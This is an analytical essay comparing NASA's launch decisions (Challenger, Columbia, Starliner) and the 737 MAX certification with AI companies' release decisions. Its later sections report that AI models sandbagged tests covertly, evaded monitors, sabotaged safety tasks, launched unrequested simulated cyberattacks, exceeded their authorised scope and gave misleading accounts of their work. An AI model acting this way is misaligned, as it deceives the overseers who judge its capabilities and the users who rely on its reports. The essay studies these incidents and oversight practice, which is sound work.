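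The designers expected the pressure of the burning fuel to close the joint more tightly. In a 1977 test the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, wanted to change the design. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same. By the end of 1982 Marshall had accepted that the backup might not work. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch.

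Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster joints, but on the shuttle's second flight it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Thiokol, the booster contractor, later calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying on the strength of that margin. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but in April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, never sealed and lost 0.171 inches.

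Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why this hadn't made NASA doubt the same analysis for the joints between the cases. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, replied that NASA blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, and that it was already testing the case joints at a higher pressure.

However, the air that technicians pumped between the rings during the leak test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. According to the Rogers Commission, as NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with problems in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. NASA and Thiokol knew of this side effect but accepted it because a ring that was not sealing could pass a lower-pressure test.

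### The call on the eve of launch

The coldest launch before the Challenger accident was in January 1985, with the O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), and more soot leaked past them than ever before. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal around it moved. At 100 degrees the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. That July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned his vice president in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew.

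On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26 degrees. By 8:45 that evening they were on a conference call with NASA managers and engineers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees, because they had never flown at a lower temperature. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch either.

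By his own account, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without such a rule, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk with his colleagues in private.

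They took half an hour. One engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading them. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then made the decision themselves. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

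Lund told the Rogers Commission that he had not noticed the burden of proof shifting that night. Thiokol's staff ended up looking for proof that the booster would fail, which they did not have and could hardly have found. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held on the day, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

The engineers might still have made a stronger case. The discussion compared two flights on which soot had leaked, one at 53 degrees and one at 75, and some people on the call took this as a sign that temperature was not the cause. They do not seem to have counted the flights without damage. The Commission's list of flights makes this possible for the 15 launches before Challenger that had the strongest leak test on the joints between the cases:

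| Joint temperature | Launches with damage or heat marks in these joints | Launches without |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63 degrees | 4 | 0 |
| 67 to 81 degrees | 2 | 9 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the six with damage would be about 1 percent. But the Commission compiled its list after the accident, and the engineers may not yet have had the results of the latest cold flight, which took place just over two weeks before the accident. Nor could anyone use these figures to predict what would happen at 31 degrees, the Commission's figure for Challenger's joint, because no shuttle had flown at a temperature close to that. The figures were a good reason to worry, but they were far from the proof that Thiokol's staff thought they needed.

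The people with the authority to launch never heard about the argument. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and his superior phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, to discuss rough seas that might keep NASA from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that managers at his level had resolved the O-ring issue and that it broke no launch rule. Aldrich, the head of spaceflight at headquarters and the launch director all said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have waited had he known. On its first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested a delay only until noon or later on launch day.

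Before the Challenger accident, NASA already had a formal process for approving launches, the Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and each level of management then certified them to the next. The paperwork for Challenger was several inches thick but contained nothing about the O-ring problem. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, later found one reason for the omission. Projects had to report every anomaly to his office, but the Marshall Space Flight Center no longer classed burned O-rings as anomalies.

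### Misconduct or routine

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". The press similarly portrayed managers as knowingly risking the crew's lives under pressure to keep to a schedule.

When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research, the Challenger launch looked to her like "a typical case of misconduct", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, explains how years of work in the archives changed her mind. She came to see the launch as a mistake by people who were mostly following their organisation's rules, and called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance. In this process, people accept a small departure from what they expected, nothing bad happens, and the departure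 becomes the standard by which they judge the next, slightly larger one.

When engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, they first treated it as a possible danger. They then analysed it, found a margin of safety and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. Managers and engineers made these judgements together, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the analyses that justified earlier launches.

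Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped the process. Both engineers and managers regarded compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of the job. The organisation's structure also obscured how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it, which she calls structural secrecy. Arguments that had taken a whole day at the lowest level of review reached the top as two pages and a ten-minute talk.

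She also found that some apparent violations were not violations. After the nozzle ring failed in 1985, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it for six flights in a row, which angered members of the Commission. But at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. Vaughan also notes that 15 working engineers took part in the call before the launch, and that the Commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching.

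Some of Vaughan's other corrections are less convincing. She writes that the Commission misrepresented a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling the joint's design unacceptable, when Ray had written that making "no change" was unacceptable. The Commission's own history of the joint quotes him correctly, and also attributes to him a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan reads Boisjoly's warning of a catastrophe as routine NASA terminology, but in the same memo Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear".

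Her critics object that she excuses the people involved. Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, Allinson accuses her of reducing the launch to administrators mechanically following procedure.

The critics' case is strongest for the night before the launch, when no rule kept Mulloy from mentioning the O-rings as he phoned Aldrich about parachutes. Vaughan better explains the years before, when dozens of people, including the later objectors, agreed to flight after flight. Her account is also more worrying for anyone designing a release gate, because it shows how honest reviewers can approve a little more damage each time, a problem a company can't fix by dismissing a reckless manager.

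### Columbia and the missing pictures

By 2003 NASA had different managers and faced a different problem, which was that pieces of insulating foam kept falling off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* describes how worried the early designers had been about this, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance issue.

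On January 16, 2003, less than 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of foam up to 27 inches long hit its left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* records that engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but the film did not show how badly the wing was damaged. The engineers tried three times to get pictures of the shuttle in orbit from the military. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures. She found no one who did, and the request was dropped.

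NASA also did not accept an offer of pictures from the government's imagery agency. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that the board's chairman blamed NASA's bureaucracy for this. In testimony reproduced by SpaceRef, a witness said the imagery agency would have helped if NASA had called the matter urgent, but that NASA had "no basis upon which to determine urgency". The pictures themselves would have been the best way to determine whether the matter was urgent. The board found that engineers had once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal to ask for pictures close to irresponsible, but never sent it.

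The space shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck its left wing during launch, and nobody knows whether pictures of the damage taken in orbit would have saved the crew. That summer, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam strike. This agrees closely with Vaughan's view of Challenger, but it is not independent support, because she joined the board's staff and helped write its report. The same pattern returned under new managers, which is better evidence for her view.

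### Two reforms

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA give control of the shuttle's technical requirements to an independent body with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now generally applies a version of this, called technical authority, to its projects. The project manager runs the project and is responsible for its budget and schedule. Specialists in engineering, safety and crew health report through a separate chain to their own chiefs at headquarters, and the project does not fund their work.

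A manager who wants to depart from a technical requirement needs these specialists to agree. If some risk to human safety remains, the specialists must find it acceptable, the people who will bear it must consent, and the manager must formally accept it. OpenAI's written rules, by contrast, let the chief executive accept the remaining risk alone.

NASA also has a formal dissent procedure:

1. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. The procedure is for disagreements important enough to need a decision from higher management.
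2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. In an emergency they can present this orally and write it up afterwards.
3. They take it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
4. Management records its decision, sends it to the dissenter and the notified managers, and keeps it with the project's records.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator.

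If someone had begun this process on the night before Challenger's launch, the third step would have taken the decision about the O-rings away from Marshall, but it is less clear that anyone would have begun it. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had had his say and that managers had the right to decide, which suggests he would have taken the first option. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call until he was told that the matter was not his concern. A formal procedure would have given him a way to respond, though using it might have offended his employer's largest customer.

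### Starliner

A good test of the reforms came in 2024 with Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Before its first crewed flight, NASA and Boeing knew that the propulsion system was leaking helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. They judged the leak too small to be dangerous. NASA's program manager said the capsule could cope with four more leaks, or with this leak if it became 100 times faster.

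Starliner took off with two astronauts on June 5, and four more leaks appeared. The thrusters were a bigger problem. Five of them failed as the capsule approached the station, and it temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026). Nobody understood at the time why the thrusters had failed. Most of them started working again, and Starliner docked safely.

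NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground. The tests suggested that heat had made a Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but NASA's engineers still could not confidently predict what would happen on the way home. Boeing maintained that the capsule was safe for the crew. On August 24 NASA decided to bring the astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule instead, citing the uncertainty about the thrusters. Starliner landed safely without them in September, after a flight of 93 days instead of the planned 8 to 14 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026). The astronauts came home the following March.

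This decision was almost the reverse of the Challenger decision. The contractor wanted to go ahead with incomplete evidence, and NASA treated the gaps as a reason to refuse. Nobody could have counted on the safe landing in August, so it does not show that NASA was too cautious. But refusing was easier than in 1986, because the crew had a safe place to wait and another company could bring them home.

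The findings NASA published in February 2026 are much less flattering. Scientific American reported that NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the "most troubling failure" was in decision-making and leadership. ARY News lists hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the work of showing that parts are fit to fly), leadership mistakes and a cultural breakdown, which together left the flight short of NASA's safety standards for carrying people. Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order of mishap* adds lax oversight and poor coordination. Isaacman blamed NASA as well as Boeing. "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space," he said in a statement quoted in Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*.

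Isaacman was not running NASA in 2024, so he could criticise its decisions without much risk to himself. But he probably had little influence on the findings. Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* notes that the investigators finished in November 2025, the month before he took office.

NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. A flight can qualify without any deaths, for example if the damage costs more than $2 million. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* lists the failure to classify the flight this way from the beginning among NASA's mistakes. Marshall had similarly decided to stop counting burned O-rings as anomalies. In both cases NASA had a procedure for serious problems, and its own staff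 decided that the problem did not qualify.

So the reforms did not prevent a launch that NASA now considers badly managed, but they may have helped NASA make a careful decision afterwards. Their role is uncertain because the spare spacecraft could explain that decision almost as well.

### What the regulator knew about the 737 MAX

Independent reviewers also need to know what they are approving. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had long delegated much of that work to employees of the manufacturers. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn of these changes.

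In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two flights triggered Boeing's MCAS software, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

### What carries over to AI

The 737 MAX may be the closest of these cases to AI development, because AI developers also often change a system after someone has approved it. New tools or broader permissions can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. An approval should therefore apply only to a specific version of the whole system, and whoever approved it should hear about later changes from someone outside the team that wants to make them.

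The engineering evidence applies less well to AI. Thiokol could cool an O-ring and time its recovery, and Columbia's investigators could fire foam at a wing. They could use physics to explain why the results mattered in flight. An engineer who is worried about an AI model usually has no such theory. But NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from before Challenger, while an AI developer can run thousands of tests in a day. The developer can easily compare the conditions in which a model failed with those in which it did not, a comparison that was missing from the Thiokol call.

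A shuttle launch had a date, which put pressure on managers but meant that everyone knew when to object. AI releases have dates too, but training and internal use can go on for months without anyone having to decide whether to continue. Normalisation of deviance can happen without a launch date. If a model gets around a restriction every few weeks and does no harm, staff may come to see this as ordinary behaviour, and a laboratory study of near misses suggests that the harmless incidents would make them feel safer. NASA's experience suggests that staff should keep reporting a familiar problem as a problem, and that the company should decide in advance how much of it would be enough to stop.

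Nobody could shut down the shuttle's boosters once they were burning, and publishing a model's weights is similarly hard to reverse. A company that can still roll a model back is in a better position, more like NASA's while Starliner was docked at the station and a second spacecraft could bring the crew home. NASA's rule on consent is harder to copy, because astronauts can agree to a risk before they fly, but the people an AI model might harm are often strangers to the company. For example, nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

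The largest difference is who investigates. AI companies mostly examine their own incidents or invite outsiders to do so on the company's terms. The Rogers Commission could demand every NASA document on the boosters, and it left its records in the National Archives. Vaughan could dispute its conclusions because she could read more than 122,000 pages of NASA's documents. Outsiders usually have no such archive to check an AI company's explanation of why it released a model.

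## Case reports of decisions to release an AI model

AI companies have no public archive like NASA's, so outsiders have to reconstruct their release decisions from company announcements, a few people who have spoken under their own names, and employees who talked to reporters anonymously. The arguments against a release rarely appear in announcements and often come from anonymous employees, whose claims readers can't easily check.

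### From GPT-2 to GPT-4o

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers objected that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and kept the model from people who wanted to study it. In August two recent graduates published a copy they had trained themselves, similar in size to the full model.

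This account comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI did not notice the misuse it had feared, but that doesn't show whether the danger was small or the nine months gave people time to prepare. Releasing the smaller versions first was sensible either way, because OpenAI could not take back the weights once it had published them.

By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company released them. That year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with the early model before the board reviewed them. It said the board approved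 the tests later. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release, even after it heard that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

OpenAI's directors were not told about the missing approval either, according to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal. An employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had raised it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

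Toner later said on *The TED AI Show* (2024) that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Altman has said that he disagrees with her recollection. In the company's defence, the launch looked minor. OpenAI called it a research preview, and developers could already use closely related models. OpenAI did not foresee how many people would want to talk to one. If executives tell directors only about the launches they consider important, directors will not hear about launches whose importance executives underestimate.

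Two Google reviewers wanted to recommend against releasing Bard, the company's competitor to ChatGPT, because they thought it could make dangerous false statements, according to The New York Times' *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023). Citing unnamed sources, the newspaper reported that Jen Gennai, who led their group, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards. Google released Bard in March 2023. In both accounts, the leaders seem to have read a list of risks without learning that the reviewers opposed the release.

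OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (The Washington Post, 2024) reports claims by unnamed employees that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date, and sent out invitations to the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the testing team said that staff had completed the tests but that this was not the best way to do them. The two sides agree that OpenAI ran the tests, but disagree about whether a bad result could still have stopped the launch.

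### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of its skill at hacking. The blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) describes how the company instead gave it to about a dozen founding partners of a programme called Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations followed, and by June the programme had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The programme was meant to let people who maintain important software find flaws in it before attackers had a comparable model.

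This was a conditional release rather than a refusal. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled and could cut off a partner at any time. But limiting access only works if the limits hold, and according to the same post, a group on the chat service Discord reached the model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. The post's conclusion that "a forbidden model is mostly forbidden to people who ask" is a little unfair, since a leak to one group is very different from a public launch.

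Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make release decisions. Here they also chose who would get early access. Two of the founding partners, Amazon and Google, are among Anthropic's largest investors. These companies run much of the world's software, so there was good reason to include them. Still, it is awkward for a developer to choose, without outside review, which companies may use a model it considers too dangerous for everyone else.

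### GPT-6 Astra, from August 7 to September 3

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for hacking, which calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's internal changes. Staff encrypted the saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. Whenever anyone used the model with tools, a monitoring system checked for misbehaviour and could summon a person to stop the work. New versions had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could widely use them as coding agents. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these rules until the work complied.

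On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI announced that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

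The evidence that Astra could do this was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In trials led by human experts, it built an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a single file.

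Showing that safeguards work is much harder, because the evidence is mostly things that did not happen. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of those that sought forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed slightly more than half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also used classifiers to block dangerous requests, applied stricter rules to accounts that looked risky, and at first gave the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

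OpenAI also had to consider whether the model might attack something without being asked. Staff gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby, known as a honeypot. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer refused to allow a step the model proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. How much these results prove depends on the number of tests. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 100 independent tests would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent.

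The post concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, using the framework's phrase. It does not say who made the decision or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. On the same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had more to do on safety but was about to launch its next model, and that there was "an obvious tension", according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. Executives rarely admit this so openly just before a launch, but his statement doesn't show how he weighed the remaining safety work against launching.

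Some of the people who knew OpenAI's safety work best had recently left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four departures by mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The US government had a voluntary review process for such models but had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether its reviewers had any real influence on a launch.

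OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are enough to discover a fault that affects many users, but not the rare and severe failures that OpenAI's framework covers.

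### The risks that OpenAI said remained

OpenAI was fairly candid about Astra's main weakness, which was that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. In its release-day summary, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. When staff told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose (sandbagging), it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when staff asked it to commit sabotage.

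Transformer quotes a stronger admission from the system card, that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it". This affects more than monitoring, because staff decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold partly by testing what it can do, and a model that can underperform unnoticed can appear less capable than it is. Sandbagging could therefore produce a false finding that a model has not reached a threshold, but it could not have produced Astra's Critical rating for hacking, because a model cannot fake a working attack by trying less hard.

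OpenAI answered that its monitors were an additional layer and that the main protection was the model's own alignment. However, the evidence for alignment also comes from tests. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks that it didn't like. His is the clearest case of an employee publicly doubting the evidence around the time of the launch, although he does not ask OpenAI to hold the model back in the remarks that Transformer quotes.

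OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of Astra, meaning that the model runs its calculations repeatedly through the same layers of the network before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that this makes a model considerably cheaper to run, which matters to business customers, but that outside safety experts feared people would sooner lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI therefore accepted a design that may have weakened one of its safeguards, at least partly for efficiency.

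Not all critics objected to releasing the model to ordinary users. A post on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, says Astra behaves much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday use and reports less nervousness about using it. It also describes the outlook as frightening once models become much more capable. Both judgements can be correct, but a release decision usually concerns only the current model, and nobody at a launch meeting is responsible for deciding whether the next three models would be acceptable if the trend continued.

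### What changed after the release

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card. It explained which tests staff had built after training and how the honeypot test was related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caveat is correct, but it would have been more useful on September 1, when OpenAI presented the clean results as part of its case for release. On September 22, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's results on a test of medical advice because staff had set up the test incorrectly.

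On September 28, the British AI Security Institute published more serious evidence, a study in which Astra misbehaved more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier model. In simulations, Astra launched unrequested cyberattacks at significantly higher rates, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's honeypot result, in which Astra never attacked and its predecessor did so more than half the time. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave well on one set of tasks and badly on another. But they make it hard to accept the general claim that Astra was OpenAI's "most aligned model to date". The publication date does not show whether OpenAI already had the institute's results on September 3. Either it had them and left important contrary evidence out of its public case for the release, or it released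 the model before an expert outside tester had reported.

On September 29 OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", agents that run all the time and use Astra for a wide range of tasks. Even if the model was the same, an agent that runs all the time has more opportunities to exceed its authority than one that answers a question and stops. The appendix at least shows that OpenAI treated the new product as needing its own safety documentation. In October the company gave a version of GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish site Geekweek.

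### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work.

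The problem with scope was that the model went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, according to the Journal's report, as reproduced in Reece's *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never find out that the model went too far.

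GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect. It showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Jain described a trade-off between the two. A model that stops at every obstacle is not very useful, but some obstacles are deliberate. If training rewards a model for finishing its tasks, it may learn to get past a deliberate restriction in the same way it gets past a bug in its code, and to report success more often than it should. Jain did not claim to know that this was the cause, and said OpenAI would look for the cause.

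The decision seems to have started with the staff who tested the model. Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers voiced the concerns, and according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, they flagged problematic behaviour during testing. Neither Associated Press nor CBS News names the person who decided. Under the Preparedness Framework, it should again have been Altman or someone he had designated. Jain, the head of safety systems, spoke for the company but may not have been able to stop the release alone. The release gate is stronger if Altman wanted to launch and gave way than if everyone agreed from the beginning, but outsiders do not know which happened.

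Jain's statement also omitted the model's scores and the threshold they had to meet. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. In the same collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and asked for a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily remove the underlying problem.

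The refusal came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company often presents new models, and Reece expected it to disappoint people whom Anthropic's latest model was already drawing away. He also presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the article to lower expectations for the conference. That may well be true, but it would explain only the timing of the news, not why the company had no new Astra to present.

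By withholding the model, OpenAI gave up only one version and several weeks. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model, the product of the expensive first stage of training, and to correct the behaviour with more reinforcement learning. This explains why Associated Press could call the decision a delay while others called it a cancellation. The case shows that a company can withhold a model when it has an older product to sell and a cheap way to try again. The decision would be harder for a company with no such product and a rival about to overtake it.

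Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. This is a good objection even if one trusts OpenAI's current leaders. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone outside the company could have stopped the October launch if OpenAI had judged the model good enough.

### GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released

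OpenAI soon had other models ready. On October 26 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, which included tests of whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. On November 17, 50 days after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for customers' hardest projects. The commercial case for releasing it was clear. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market listing, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The people who decided to release the model certainly knew about the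 listing and the fundraising, but the timing does not show that either influenced their decision.

On safety, OpenAI justified the release by saying that the new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra and had the company's strongest safeguards so far. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's finding that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent might say that it had finished a report without mentioning that it had been unable to open one of the files. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

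GPT-6.1 Astra had failed partly because of how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its work, but OpenAI released it. The company may have had a good reason, since the new model's lapses could be much rarer or milder than those of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it apparently did not share the failure on scope. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had changed its standard without both models' scores on the same test and the score that OpenAI required.

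Another problem with the comparison to GPT-6 Astra is that if each new model only has to behave about as well as the last, the standard depends on what the company released before. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also OpenAI's second flagship release in a row that was harder to monitor than its predecessor, at least in some tests.

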